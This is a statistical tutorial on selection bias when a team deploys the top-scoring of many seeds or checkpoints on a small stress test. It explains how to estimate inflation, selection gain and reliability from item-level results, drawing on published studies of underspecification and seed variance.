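# Selection bias when choosing the best of many trained models on a stress test

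## Why the top scorer on a stress test looks better than it is

A team that builds a machine-learning model will often train it several times, score every copy on a difficult test, and deploy the copy with the highest score. On average, that score is too high, even if the test is fair and scored correctly. A copy ranks first partly because it is good and partly because the test happened to contain items that suited it, and that luck does not carry over to new items. Statisticians call this effect selection bias. An older name for it is the winner's curse, because it affects whichever copy comes first.

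### How one pipeline produces many models

A neural network starts training from random weights and sees its training data in a random order. An arbitrary number, the random seed, determines both, so running the same code on the same data with a different seed produces a different model. Each model that the team might deploy is called a candidate. Candidates from one pipeline tend to score almost the same on ordinary test data, which come from the same source as the training data.

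D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, call a pipeline underspecified when it can produce many models with equally good scores on ordinary data. Such models can still behave very differently elsewhere. One of their examples is a textbook epidemic model with two unknowns: how fast infected people infect others, and how long a person stays infectious. Early in an outbreak, when almost everyone is still susceptible, cases grow exponentially at a rate equal to the transmission rate minus one over the infectious period. Case counts from those weeks determine only that difference, so fast transmission with a short infectious period fits them as well as slow transmission with a long one. Yet the two versions can predict peaks that differ by orders of magnitude. The fitting procedure produced one version or the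 other depending on the starting value of its search.

In deep learning, the seed serves as that starting value. D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 image classifiers from different seeds. All scored close to 75.9% on ordinary photographs, but their scores varied far more on some kinds of corrupted photograph.

A stress test evaluates a model on inputs built to probe behaviour that ordinary test data do not cover. It may use data from a changed source, such as blurred images or images from a camera not used in training. It may score the model separately on subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Or it may alter one detail of an input and check whether the output changes when it should not. The stress set is the n items used in the test. Stress sets are often small because somebody has to find or make the items. For a model that detects eye disease, D'Amour and colleagues had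 3,712 images in the standard test set and 287 from the unfamiliar camera.

Choosing a different seed cannot fix some failures. If doctors have drawn ink marks around the cancerous moles in the training photographs, training rewards every copy of the model for relying on ink. Underspecification is more hopeful, because a good model may already be among the candidates, even though the ordinary test cannot identify it. A sensible plan is to train 20 candidates, run the stress test on all of them, and keep the winner, the candidate with the highest measured score. Retraining takes computing time but needs no new data or ideas. However, it is a mistake to treat the winner's score as an unbiased estimate of its true performance.

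### Twenty identical models

A candidate's true stress score is the score it would get on an unlimited number of items like those in the stress set. The team can't observe this score. It sees only the measured score, which is the share of the n items in the stress set that the candidate got right.

The gap between the winner's measured score and its true score is easiest to see when all the candidates are equally good. Suppose that 20 candidates each have a true stress score of exactly 80%, and that the team scores each one on its own separate set of 400 items. Each candidate should get about 320 right, depending on which items it drew. The standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 400) = 0.02, or 2 points, so about two thirds of the candidates will score between 78% and 82%. The highest of 20 draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will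 therefore score about 80 + 1.87 × 2 = 83.7%, and the candidate in last place about 76%.

That table would show a spread of more than seven points and a clear leader. The leader is ahead because it happened to draw about 15 more items it could answer than expected. The team is very unlikely to avoid this problem by luck, because the chance that all 20 candidates score below 80% is less than one in a million.

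If the team tests the winner on 400 fresh items, it will score about 80%, its true level, and lose nearly four points of its lead. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. The candidate in last place will rise by about as much. If the team retests all 20, the top score will again be about 83.7%, but the odds are 19 to 1 that a different candidate will get it. A team that did not expect this would look for a cause, such as harder items or a degraded model, and might well find one that sounded right. Where candidates really do differ, the winner loses only part of its lead, because the rest was real. A confirmation set is a set of fresh items that the team keeps out of the selection and uses once, to measure the chosen model.

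The bias does not depend on the candidates being identical, or on the bell curve. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof that assumes only that each single score is right on average. Compare the winner with the candidate that is truly best, which may or may not be the same model. The winner's measured score is at least as high as the best candidate's measured score, or it would not have won. The best candidate's measured score is, on average, equal to its true score. And the best candidate's true score is at least as high as the winner's. Put together:

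average measured score of the winner ≥ true score of the best candidate ≥ average true score of the winner

On average, the winner's reported score is at least as high as the true score of the best model in the batch, so a team that takes that score at face value may be claiming a performance that none of its models has.

### Inflation, selection gain and regret

Three quantities matter here, and people who argue about whether "the best seed" is a fair choice are often talking about different ones.

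*Inflation* is the winner's measured score minus its true stress score. It matters to anyone who uses the score itself, whether to report it, compare it with a rival system's, or check it against a release threshold. If the team with 20 identical models had to show a stress score of 82% before deployment, its winner would score at least that more than nine times in ten, although no model's true score reaches 82%.

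*Selection gain* is the winner's true stress score minus the average true score of all the candidates. It measures how much the team gained by training and testing 20 models instead of training one and deploying it. The team can use it to judge whether the exercise was worth the computing time and whether to repeat it for the next model.

*Regret* is the true score of the best candidate minus the true score of the winner. A team should consider regret when deciding whether to collect more stress items before it commits to a model.

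For the 20 identical models, inflation averages 3.7 points, while regret and selection gain are exactly zero. Picking the top scorer neither helps nor hurts, but its score is too high on average. If one candidate instead has a true score of 90% and the rest stay at 80%, that candidate will win almost every time. Its score will be close to unbiased, regret will be near zero, and the selection gain will be 9.5 points. Large inflation is therefore not a reason to avoid deploying the winner. As long as the test is equally noisy for every candidate and the team knows nothing else that separates them, the top scorer is still the best choice, even though it is likely to be worse than its score suggests.

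### Where the idea comes from

Thaler (1988) credits the first discussion of the winner's curse to Capen, Clapp and Campbell, three engineers at the Atlantic Richfield oil company who wrote in 1971 about auctions of drilling rights. Even if the companies' estimates of a tract's value are correct on average, "the highest bidder tends to be one who has overvalued the prize", in the engineers' words as quoted in *On Competitive Bidding*. Thaler recommends demonstrating this in a classroom by auctioning a jar of coins. The average bid will very likely be below the value of the coins and the winning bid above it.

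An auction has many bidders with one estimate each, whereas a team choosing a model makes all the estimates itself, so research on single decision-makers is more relevant. Harrison and March (1984) used the term "postdecision surprise" for the gap between what a chosen option delivers and what the chooser expected of it. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that someone who ranks options by estimated value and takes the top one should expect to be disappointed, even if every estimate is unbiased. A 2026 post on a statistics blog, also titled *The optimizer's curse*, traces the name to their paper.

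Two of Smith and Winkler's observations also apply to stress tests. First, the disappointment shrinks as the options' true values move further apart, because the best option then wins more reliably. (Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected the disappointment figures originally printed for this point but kept the conclusion.) Second, shared errors reduce the disappointment. Ben-Haim reproduces their example of two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75% of the time, and the chooser will pick it. If both estimates always err together, the chosen one is too high only half the time, and the bias is gone. Candidate models tested on the same stress items share much of their error in the same way.

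The standard machine learning reference is Cawley and Talbot's *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation* (2010). They studied the tuning of a classifier's settings against a score computed on a limited sample. They repeated the tuning on 1,000 samples of 64 examples each, using artificial data for which they could calculate the true error. The score used for tuning improved throughout, while the true error improved for roughly the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly got worse.

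The same thing happened on real data, in a heart disease benchmark. A version of the classifier with many settings to tune got a better selection score than a simpler version (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better) but made more mistakes on the test data (22.8% against 16.7%). Cawley and Talbot also found that careless evaluation could produce a bias larger than the differences between the learning algorithms being compared. Their setting is riskier than a choice among 20 finished models, because tuning can keep creating new models that fit the quirks of the sample, so that more searching makes the result worse. Picking the top scorer from a fixed list, with equally noisy scores, does no worse on average than picking at random.

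### Checkpoints that shrank

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, describes training a language model with 4 billion parameters to answer questions by searching a text collection. Verma at first chose among checkpoints, copies of the model saved at different steps of training, using about 36 questions per dataset. The checkpoint from step 750 scored 41.7% on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, matching the published result of Search-R1, a search agent with 7 billion parameters. It scored 66.7% on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, beating another agent of that size.

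On 500 questions per dataset, the same checkpoint scored 55.6% and 35.0%. Both comparisons with the larger agents no longer held, and neighbouring checkpoints swapped ranks.

Verma attributes the falls of 11 and 7 points to sampling noise, which is plausible. With 36 questions, the standard error of a score in this range is about 8 points, so the falls are about 1.4 and 0.8 standard errors, which is unremarkable for a checkpoint picked as the best of a series. But noise may not be the only cause, because checkpoints from a single run also differ in how much training they have had. Verma reports two evaluations of the best version of the agent, both on 500 samples, which gave overall averages of 30.8% and 23.1%. That gap is too wide for sampling noise, and Verma leaves it unresolved. Possible causes include the question file, the method of extracting answers and the state of the search tool.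 If changes in procedure can move a score by nearly eight points, they may account for some of the earlier fall too. The choice of best version did hold up, since both larger evaluations agreed on it.

### A running example

Most real choices lie between 20 identical models and one model far ahead of the rest. In a hypothetical example, a team scores 20 candidates from one pipeline on the same 500 stress items. Their average stress accuracy is 70%. For any two candidates, exactly one is right on 10% of the items (50 of 500), and this share is the discordance rate, q. The standard deviation of their true stress scores, called the true spread, s, is 1 point. Every figure for these models is calculated from these assumptions.

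A single score of 70% on 500 items has a standard error of about 2 points, twice the true spread. The ranking is more reliable than this suggests because part of the error is common to all 20 candidates. For example, an item that they all fail lowers every score equally, so it doesn't change their order. Only the error that differs between candidates scored on the same items can put the wrong one on top. The standard deviation of that error is the candidate-specific noise, e, which is about 1 point in this example, the same as the true spread.

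Reliability is the share of the variance in measured scores that reflects true differences, s²/(s² + e²). Here it is 1/(1 + 1), or one half, so about half of the winner's expected lead over the average candidate is luck.

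## Calculating how much of the lead is luck

A team can calculate how much of the winner's lead to expect from luck using the number of candidates K, the number of items n, the discordance rate q and the true spread s. It already knows K and n, and can find q by counting. It has to estimate s from the scores, which is harder because noise also spreads the scores.

### Three parts of a measured score

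Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, splits a model's score on one item into the model's own level, an item effect that all the models share because some items are harder than others, and a remainder specific to that model on that item. Averaging over the n items gives:

measured score = true score + shared error + candidate-specific noise

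The shared error is positive when the stress set happens to be easier than usual for items of its kind. The candidate-specific noise is positive when the set contains more items than usual that suit one candidate. Both average to zero over many possible stress sets.

The shared error adds the same amount to every score, so it cannot change the ranking. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (De la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that adding a constant to all the scores does not change the selection bias either.

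However, the shared error does change the score the team reports. In the running example, a single score has an error variance of 4.2 squared points. Candidate-specific noise accounts for 1 of this and the remaining 3.2 is shared, so the shared error has a standard deviation of about 1.8 points. It would average out over many stress sets, but the team has only one.

### From disagreements to noise

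We can find the size of the candidate-specific noise by comparing two candidates, A and B. Each item gets a value of +1 if only A gets it right, −1 if only B does, and 0 if both are right or both are wrong. The average of these values is the difference between the two scores. Items on which A and B agree add nothing to this difference, however hard they are, so the shared error cancels.

A share q of the items has a value of +1 or −1, and either value squared is 1. The variance per item is therefore q minus the square of the true difference between A and B. For two candidates that are 1 point apart, that correction is 0.0001, which is negligible beside a q of 0.1. The variance of the difference in scores is thus about q/n. Each candidate contributes its own noise to the difference, with variance e², so 2e² is about q/n and:

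e² ≈ q/(2n)

With q at 0.1 and n at 500, e² is 0.0001 and e is 0.01, or 1 point.

Anyone with the item-by-item results can calculate q for every pair of candidates and take the average. Readers who have only the published scores can estimate it. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) compared more than 100,000 pairs of language models and found that the variance of the per-item difference was usually close to p(1−p), where p is the accuracy. At 70% accuracy, q would be about 21%. The running example uses 10% because copies from one pipeline should agree more often than unrelated models. If q were 21%, e would be 1.4 points and reliability would drop from 0.5 to 0.32.

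Language models also disagree because the same model can answer a question correctly once and wrongly the next time. Wang found that this prediction noise is typically larger than the noise from the choice of questions. Averaging several answers per question reduces it without adding questions. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, the difference between two typical models at 50% accuracy has a standard error of about 4 points when each answers every problem once, and 1 to 2 points after averaging. Averaged scores can fall between right and wrong, so e² is then half the variance of the per-question difference, divided by n.

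### Splitting the lead

Suppose that the true scores in the pool follow a normal distribution with standard deviation s, and the candidate-specific noise follows one with standard deviation e. Around their common level, the measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(s² + e²). The highest of K draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, κ standard deviations above the mean, where κ depends only on K. The winner's expected lead over the pool average is therefore:

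measured lead = κ√(s² + e²)

A table from the University of Washington gives κ as 0.56 for 2 candidates, 1.16 for 5, 1.54 for 10 and 1.87 for 20. *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026) reports the expected distance between the highest and lowest of 100 draws, and half that distance gives a κ of 2.51 for 100 candidates. The same post approximates κ for K candidates as the inverse normal function of (K − 0.375)/(K + 0.25), which fits in a spreadsheet cell.

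The next step is to divide the lead into quality and luck. When s and e are equal, the winner's lead is the sum of two unknown amounts from the same distribution. Knowing the total gives no reason to think that one is larger than the other, so the best guess for each is half. When s and e differ, the expected shares are proportional to the variances, and the real share is the reliability, s²/(s² + e²). This gives:

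selection gain = reliability × measured lead = κs²/√(s² + e²)

inflation = the rest of the lead = κe²/√(s² + e²)

Hu and Tang (2026) derive these results from the same three-part model in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, and point out that the formula for the selection gain is the breeder's equation from animal breeding. A farmer who breeds only from the heaviest animals gets offspring that are heavier than average but lighter than their parents, because only part of the parents' advantage was heritable. In model selection, reliability takes the place of heritability.

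For the running example, with 20 candidates and a true spread of 1 point, the calculated averages in percentage points are:

| Items | Noise e | Reliability | Measured lead | Selection gain | Inflation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 | 2.0 | 0.2 | 4.18 | 0.84 | 3.34 |
| 500 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 2.64 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.09 | 1.67 | 0.42 |

The winner on the smallest test has the highest reported score but the lowest true score. With 125 items, the team would on average report 74.2% for a model whose true score is 70.8%. With 2,000 items, it would report 72.1% for a model whose true score is 71.7%. Someone who compared the two reports without looking at the number of items would prefer the worse model.

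If the candidates are identical, inflation shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of items, so four times as many items halve it. If the candidates differ, inflation falls faster than that, because more items also make a good candidate more likely to win. Going from 500 to 2,000 items then cuts inflation by more than two thirds.

These are averages, and the error on a single stress set can be very different. With 500 items, the winner's score is too high by 1.32 points on average, but the standard deviation is about 2 points, mostly because of the shared error. On roughly one stress set in four, the winner's score is too low.

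### Adding candidates

The number of candidates affects the result only through κ, which grows slowly. With 500 items, the expected lead is 1.64 points for 5 candidates, 2.64 for 20 and 3.55 for 100. Half of the lead is real in each case, because reliability does not depend on the number of candidates. Training 80 more models after the first 20 would raise the winner's true score and its inflation by about 0.45 points each. Collecting 1,500 more items instead would raise the true score by 0.35 points and cut inflation by 0.9. The better choice depends on the price of a training run and of a labelled item, and on whether anyone will rely on the reported score.

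Many papers replace κ with √(2 ln K), which needs no table. *Harness Evolution Hits a Ceiling* (2026) proves that inflation cannot exceed this quantity times the scale of the noise if the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. But this upper bound is a poor estimate of κ for small pools. It is 2.45 for 20 candidates, where κ is 1.87, and Hu and Tang note that it is 1.67 for 4 candidates, where κ is 1.03.

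Setting s to zero gives the lead expected from luck alone, which is 1.87 points in the running example. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) uses a similar estimate for programs that repeatedly reword a language model's instructions and keep the best-scoring version. One such program improved its validation score by 1.3 points, well below what luck could produce over that many attempts, so the gain was weak evidence of a real improvement. The paper uses the estimate as a rough guide to scale, not as a significance test.

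### Shared or separate items

The formula for e holds only if all the candidates are tested on the same items. If each candidate is tested on a different set, some sets will be easier than others, and the whole error of a score becomes candidate-specific. A team with 500 items and 20 candidates would also have only 25 items for each, which would raise the standard error of a score to 9.2 points. The formulas then give an inflation of about 17 points and a selection gain of 0.2, compared with 1.3 for both when all the candidates share the 500 items.

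In *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise*, Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian (2026) measured this difference on real models. Their candidates were small classifiers and eight configurations of one language model, which varied the randomness of its answers, the number of worked examples in the prompt, and whether it reasoned step by step. They scored every candidate once on a large collection of items and treated the result as its true score. They then drew small test sets from the collection, 20,000 times for each of 448 selection pipelines. The pipelines differed in the dataset, the number of candidates, the number of items, and whether all candidates were tested on the same items.

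Their measure of bias, which they call optimism, is the winner's measured score minus the true score of the best candidate. It equals inflation minus regret. With the same total number of items, giving each candidate a separate set produced a median of 4.9 times as much optimism as having all candidates share one set, and the middle half of the ratios ran from 3.1 to 8.6. Sharing produced less optimism in all 220 comparisons precise enough to judge. On MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions, optimism was 3.1 points when eight candidates shared 64 questions and 18.9 points when each had its own eight. Adding regret gives inflations of 3.5 and 21.4 points.

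One of their pools, 16 copies of a handwritten-digit classifier that differed only in random seed, closely resembles the running example. The copies' true accuracies spanned 2.4 points. For normally distributed scores, that corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.7 points, not far from the 1 point that the example assumes. When eight of these copies were tested on the same 64 items, optimism was 0.8 points, compared with 2.1 when they were tested on separate items. Viakhirev and colleagues conclude that selection bias accounted for most, but not all, of the best seed's apparent gain.

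The models were small and the items came from ordinary benchmarks, so a team should not expect the same figures on its own stress test. The advantage of sharing is more general, because the shared error cancels. But this requires that items hard for one candidate tend to be hard for the others. That was true of every pair of candidates in eight of the nine pools, and the ninth contained a pair whose errors were slightly negatively correlated.

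### Where the formulas go wrong

The formulas assume normal distributions, equal noise and independent items, any of which may not hold in a real pool. They mislead most when the pool has one very bad candidate. Suppose that 19 of the 20 candidates are equally good and the last, whose training went wrong, is 10 points worse. The standard deviation of the true scores is then 2.2 points and, with e at 1 point, the formula gives a reliability of 0.83. But the winner will come from the 19 equal candidates, and its true score is only 0.5 points above the pool average, which the failed candidate lowers. Its expected lead is 2.34 points, so the correct share is 0.21. A large spread helps selection only if it separates the candidates near the top. Hu and Tang found the same error in their data on language models that rewrite their own instructions, where occasional disastrous rewrites made the formula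 overstate reliability.

A pool can also be easier to rank than the formula implies. Smith and Winkler simulated three options with evenly spaced true values. The average disappointment was 0.54 noise units when the spacing equalled the standard deviation of the noise, and 0.21 when the spacing was twice that. The formula gives higher values, 0.60 and 0.38, because it averages over pools in which the best two candidates sometimes lie very close together, which never happens when the values are evenly spaced.

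When some scores are noisier than others, choosing the top score favours the candidates with the noisiest scores. If all 20 candidates are equally good, but the noise is 2 points for ten of them and 1 point for the rest, one of the noisier ten will come first nearly nine times in ten. This is a risk when a team scores some candidates on fewer items, for example because an evaluation crashed. The risk is smaller when all the candidates answer the same items at similar accuracy. In the pools that Viakhirev and colleagues studied, the largest per-item variance was between 1.15 and 1.81 times the smallest.

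A stress set with related items contains less information than its size suggests. If the 500 stress images consisted of 250 images and a near-copy of each, and every candidate treated both copies in the same way, e would be 1.4 points and reliability one third. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the example of DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Treating the questions as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 for a model's score, while allowing for questions that share a passage gave 1.34. For a choice between candidates, it matters whether their disagreements cluster in the same way. A team can check by adding up the differences between two candidates within each passage, patient or source image, and computing the variance from those totals.

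Candidates can also be related, as when twenty checkpoints come from five training runs, four from each. Checkpoints from the same run tend to be lucky on the same items, so the pool behaves like one with between 5 and 20 independent members, and κ lies between 1.16 and 1.87.

Finally, the normal distribution describes scores poorly when there are very few items or when accuracy is close to 100%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on it below a few hundred items. It usually overstates selection bias. Viakhirev and colleagues divided the optimism they measured by the optimism predicted by a normal model with the same variances and correlations. The median ratio was 0.60 with a total of 16 items and 0.96 with 1,024. The error was much larger for the digit classifiers that differed only in seed, which were all more than 95% accurate. With eight items each, the normal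 model predicted an optimism of 7.6 points, but the actual optimism was 2.1 points, because no candidate can score above 100%.

### Limits that hold for any distribution

Viakhirev and colleagues also proved how large the bias can get when nothing is known about the shape of the noise. The winner's error cannot be larger than the largest error in the pool, whatever the true scores are, so a limit on the expected largest error is also a limit on inflation. Their limits take the form c√V, where V is the sum of the error variances of all the candidates and c depends on how the errors are related:

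- If the errors are independent, as with separate items, c = √((K−1)/(2K)), which is 0.69 for 20 candidates.
- If no two candidates have negatively correlated errors, as is usual with shared items, c = (K−1)/K, which is 0.95 for 20 candidates.

Both constants are sharp, meaning that some pattern of noise reaches them exactly, and the proofs are computer-checked.

In the running example, each score has a standard error of 2.05 points, so √V is 2.05 × √20, or 9.2 points. The limit on the inflation is 8.7 points if all 20 candidates are tested on the same 500 items, and 6.3 points if each has its own 500 items. It is misleading that the shared design has the higher limit, since the normal formulas give an inflation of 1.3 points for shared items and 3.4 points for separate items. The limit for shared items is loose because V includes the shared error, which doesn't affect which candidate wins.

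A more general inequality in the same paper uses each candidate's error minus the pool's average error, which removes the shared error and lowers the limit for shared items to (K−1)e/√K, or 4.2 points. If the candidate-specific noise is also independent between candidates, the first constant applies to that noise alone and gives a limit of 3.1 points.

Even these limits are far above what a team is likely to see. Viakhirev and colleagues construct a pattern of errors that reaches the limit for independent errors. In it, one candidate has no measurement error, while most of the others usually score slightly too low and occasionally much too high. No pool in the study had this pattern. At the median, the expected largest error was 75% of its limit with separate items and 37% with shared ones. The gap widens as the pool grows, because the limits increase roughly with the square root of K and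 κ increases far more slowly.

The limits are useful to someone who has only a published score, the number of candidates and the number of items, and cannot count disagreements. Suppose a winner chosen from 20 candidates on 500 shared items beats a release threshold by 10 points. Selection bias alone is an unlikely explanation, because its average could not exceed 8.7 points even under the worst pattern of noise. If the margin were 3 points, selection bias alone might explain it, and judging whether it does would require counting q and estimating s.

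## Checking whether the candidates really differ

A ranking alone does not show that the candidates really differ. To check, a team needs a table of the full results, with a row for each stress item, a column for each candidate, and a 1 or a 0 in each cell for a right or wrong answer. The team can use this table to estimate the true spread in the candidates' performance, test whether they differ at all, and check whether those that do well on half of the items also do well on the other half.

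### Subtracting the noise

On average, the variance of the measured scores is s² + e², and e² is about q/(2n). Subtracting the noise leaves the true variance:

estimated s² = variance of the measured scores − q/(2n)

The variance here is the usual sample variance, which divides by K − 1. q can be computed item by item, without comparing the candidates pair by pair. If k of the K candidates get an item right, the share of pairs that disagree on it is 2k(K − k)/(K(K − 1)), and q is the average of this share over all items. An item that 15 of 20 candidates get right contributes 0.39, while one that all of them get right, or all get wrong, contributes 0.

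In the running example, suppose the measured scores have a standard deviation of 1.41 points, or a variance of 2 squared points. With q at 10% and 500 items, q/(2n) is 1 squared point. Subtracting this from the variance leaves 1 squared point for s², so the estimated true spread is 1 point and the reliability is one half.

Jordan (2023) proved in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets* that the same formula, apart from a factor of n/(n − 1), is right on average. For 500 items, that factor is 1.002.

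Noise still needs to be subtracted from the spread in scores when the test is fixed and the models answer deterministically, because a fixed set of items suits some candidates better than others by chance. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares training runs of a language model under these conditions and attributes all of the spread in their scores to training. At least half of the variance probably does reflect true differences, because the spread was roughly twice the sampling error that researchers usually quote, and candidate-specific noise is normally smaller than that error.

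When language models answer with randomness, q also includes prediction noise. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) measured how often language models switched between refusing and answering the same harmful request. The average flip rate was 19.4% at a common randomness setting and 7.8% at the lowest. The subtraction also removes the effect of these flips. Running each candidate twice on the same items shows how much of q comes from the flips.

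### How little 20 candidates reveal

A variance computed from 20 numbers is imprecise. If the scores follow a normal distribution, an observed variance of 2 squared points has a 95% confidence interval from about 1.2 to 4.3. After subtracting 1 for noise, the true spread could be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.8 points, and the reliability from 0.14 to 0.77. The winner's lead could therefore be mostly luck or mostly real.

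The estimate can be negative if the scores happen to be closer together than noise alone would usually produce. When the true spread is 1 point, this occurs on about 4% of stress sets. The team should then treat the spread as small and uncertain, but should not conclude that the candidates are identical.

Adding a few more candidates does not help much. In *Memory or a Clock?*, Reveron-Fonseca (2026) trained 30 copies each of two small networks to find a red ball in a grid world and tested them on 64 maps. For the simpler network, the estimated variance between seeds was 0.0032 (interval 0.0012 to 0.0053), which corresponds to a true spread of 5.7 points (3.5 to 7.3).

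Reveron-Fonseca also replayed every trained network on the same maps with new random choices of action. The scores of the simpler network's copies had a correlation of 0.70 between two replays. This overstates how reliable the ranking would be on new maps, because a copy that happened to suit the original maps kept its advantage in both replays. The reliability on new maps is about 0.58, calculated from the published variances. Repeating a test on the same items measures the randomness in a model's behaviour but not the effect of which items the team happened to collect.

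Reducing scores to a pass or fail makes it harder to tell whether candidates really differ. For the other network, which had a memory, randomness in the evaluation accounted for 16% of the variance between seeds in the final score, but 76% of the variance in a yes-or-no verdict on whether the network had learned the task. Replaying the tests changed that verdict for 8 of the 30 copies. It is therefore better to estimate the spread between candidates from their scores than from pass-or-fail verdicts.

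### Testing for no difference at all

If all the candidates were equally good, only chance would determine which of them got a given item right. A permutation test simulates this by shuffling the 1s and 0s among the candidates within each row of the table, which keeps the difficulty of every item but breaks any link between a candidate and its results. The team then recalculates the variance of the 20 scores. After several thousand repetitions, the p-value is the share of shuffled tables in which this variance is at least as large as in the real table. If some items are related, such as several photographs of one patient, the team should apply the same shuffle to every item in the group.

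Cochran's Q, a standard statistical test for tables of this kind, gives nearly the same answer without shuffling. With q as defined above, it simplifies to:

Q = (K − 1) × variance of the measured scores / (q/(2n))

If the candidates do not differ, Q follows a chi-squared distribution with K − 1 degrees of freedom. With 20 candidates, Q then averages 19 and exceeds 30.1 5% of the time. In the running example, the measured variance is twice the noise variance, so Q is 38 and the p-value is about 0.006.

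That is a typical result, but some stress sets would give a less clear one. The chance of detecting a true spread of 1 point at the 5% level depends heavily on the number of items:

| Items | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 125 | 19% |
| 500 | 72% |
| 2,000 | over 99% |

A team with 125 items would miss a real difference four times out of five, so a high p-value there is weak evidence that the candidates are equal. With tens of thousands of items, though, the test can detect differences too small to matter. In both cases, the team needs the estimate of s to see how much it can gain by choosing among the candidates.

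### Splitting the items in half

A team can also check whether success on some items carries over to others. It splits the items at random into two halves, scores every candidate on each half, and correlates the two sets of scores. Scores on a half have twice the noise variance of scores on the full set, so the expected correlation is s²/(s² + 2e²), or one third in the running example. The Spearman–Brown formula from psychological testing converts a correlation r between halves into the reliability of the full set, 2r/(1 + r). For r = 1/3 this gives one half, the same result as the subtraction.

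This method needs no formula for the noise, so it also works for scores that are not simple averages of right and wrong answers, such as the gap in accuracy between two groups of patients. However, it is less precise than the subtraction. With 20 candidates, a correlation of 0.33 has a 95% interval from −0.13 to 0.68. Averaging over many random splits removes the luck of any one split, but it does not fix the imprecision that comes from having few candidates. Related items must go into the same half, because otherwise the luck they share can be mistaken for a real difference in quality between candidates.

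### Fifty copies of an image classifier

How much models trained from different seeds truly differ depends on the stress test. In the founding study of these differences, D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies' accuracy had a standard deviation of only 0.1 points on ImageNet, a large collection of ordinary photographs, and 0.2 points on ObjectNet, which shows everyday objects in unusual positions and settings. On heavily pixelated versions of the ImageNet photographs, the standard deviation was 2.4 points, around an average accuracy of 19.7%.

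The pixelated set copies the 50,000 images of the ImageNet validation set. At that size the standard error of a score is below 0.2 points, so nearly all of the 2.4-point spread between seeds must be real. Few teams have a stress set that large. Based on the published figures, with about 275 images (0.197 × 0.803 / 0.024²) the standard error of a single score would be 2.4 points, as large as the spread between seeds. If all the candidates share the images and q is about p(1 − p), the candidate-specific part of that noise would match the seed spread at about 140 images.

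Pixelation was an extreme case. For motion blur, the standard deviation was 0.7 points, and the same calculation gives about 1,800 images for a single score. The pattern also changed with the model. Across 30 copies of a larger classifier, which started from the same pre-trained network, the standard deviation was 0.8 points on pixelated images and 1.9 on images with altered contrast, compared with 0.8 on altered contrast for ResNet-50. A team therefore cannot reuse a value of s from another pipeline or from another stress test on its own pipeline.

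D'Amour and colleagues used permutation tests to compare the observed spread with the spread expected if errors fell at random among the copies. The p-value was 0.002 for ObjectNet and 0.203 for ImageNet, so the copies probably differed on the stress test, but chance could explain their spread on ordinary photographs. Even statistically significant differences may be too small to be useful. With a spread of 0.2 points, the best of 20 copies would on average be less than 0.4 points better than a typical one, even if the team could identify it without error.

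Their medical results are less clear. Ten copies of the eye disease model differed more in AUC (the probability that a model ranks a diseased eye above a healthy one) on images from the unfamiliar camera than on the standard test set. A test comparing the two standard deviations gave a p-value of 0.007. As D'Amour and colleagues describe it, though, this test does not correct for the extra noise from a smaller test set. Ten equally good models would show a spread about 3.6 times (the square root of 12.9) as large on the new camera's 287 images as on the standard set's 3,712, so the small p-value does not establish that the models differ more on the new camera. A comparison of two of the copies is better evidence. Their predicted risks matched the actual frequency of disease about equally well on the familiar cameras, but very differently on the new one.

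For a model that classifies skin conditions, D'Amour and colleagues did address the problem of small groups. They shuffled the skin-type labels among the test images and checked whether the accuracy of ten copies varied more within a real skin type than within a random group of the same size. Skin types II and IV had looked the most variable:

| Skin type | Images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
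| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only type IV stood out, and four independent tests have an 11% chance of producing at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower by luck. D'Amour and colleagues call these results exploratory. Much of the spread that looked like unequal treatment of skin types could be sampling noise.

### Whether a lucky seed stays lucky

Jordan ran the split-half check on enough networks to make the estimates precise. He trained 60,000 networks at each of four training lengths to sort small photographs from CIFAR-10 into ten categories. After 64 passes through the training data, average accuracy on the 10,000 test images was 94.42%, and the luckiest seeds exceeded 95%. Someone who published only the best seed could claim to have cut errors by more than a tenth.

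Jordan then divided the test images into two halves of 5,000. The top quarter of networks on one half beat the other networks by an average of 0.02 points on the other half. The best network on the first half scored below average on the second. The estimated true standard deviation was 0.033 points, while the measured one was about 0.15. These figures imply that if a team chose the best of 20 such networks, its measured lead over the average network would be 0.28 points on average, of which 0.01 would be real.

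The result was very different for networks that had trained for only four passes, and for one of two versions of BERT, a language model that Jordan trained 1,000 times per version to recognise paraphrases. Reliability in this table is calculated from Jordan's standard deviations, which are in percentage points:

| Models | Test items | Measured spread | True spread | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
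| CIFAR-10, 4 passes | 10,000 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.86 |
| CIFAR-10, 64 passes | 10,000 | 0.15 | 0.033 | 0.05 |
| ImageNet classifier | 50,000 | 0.118 | 0.034 | 0.08 |
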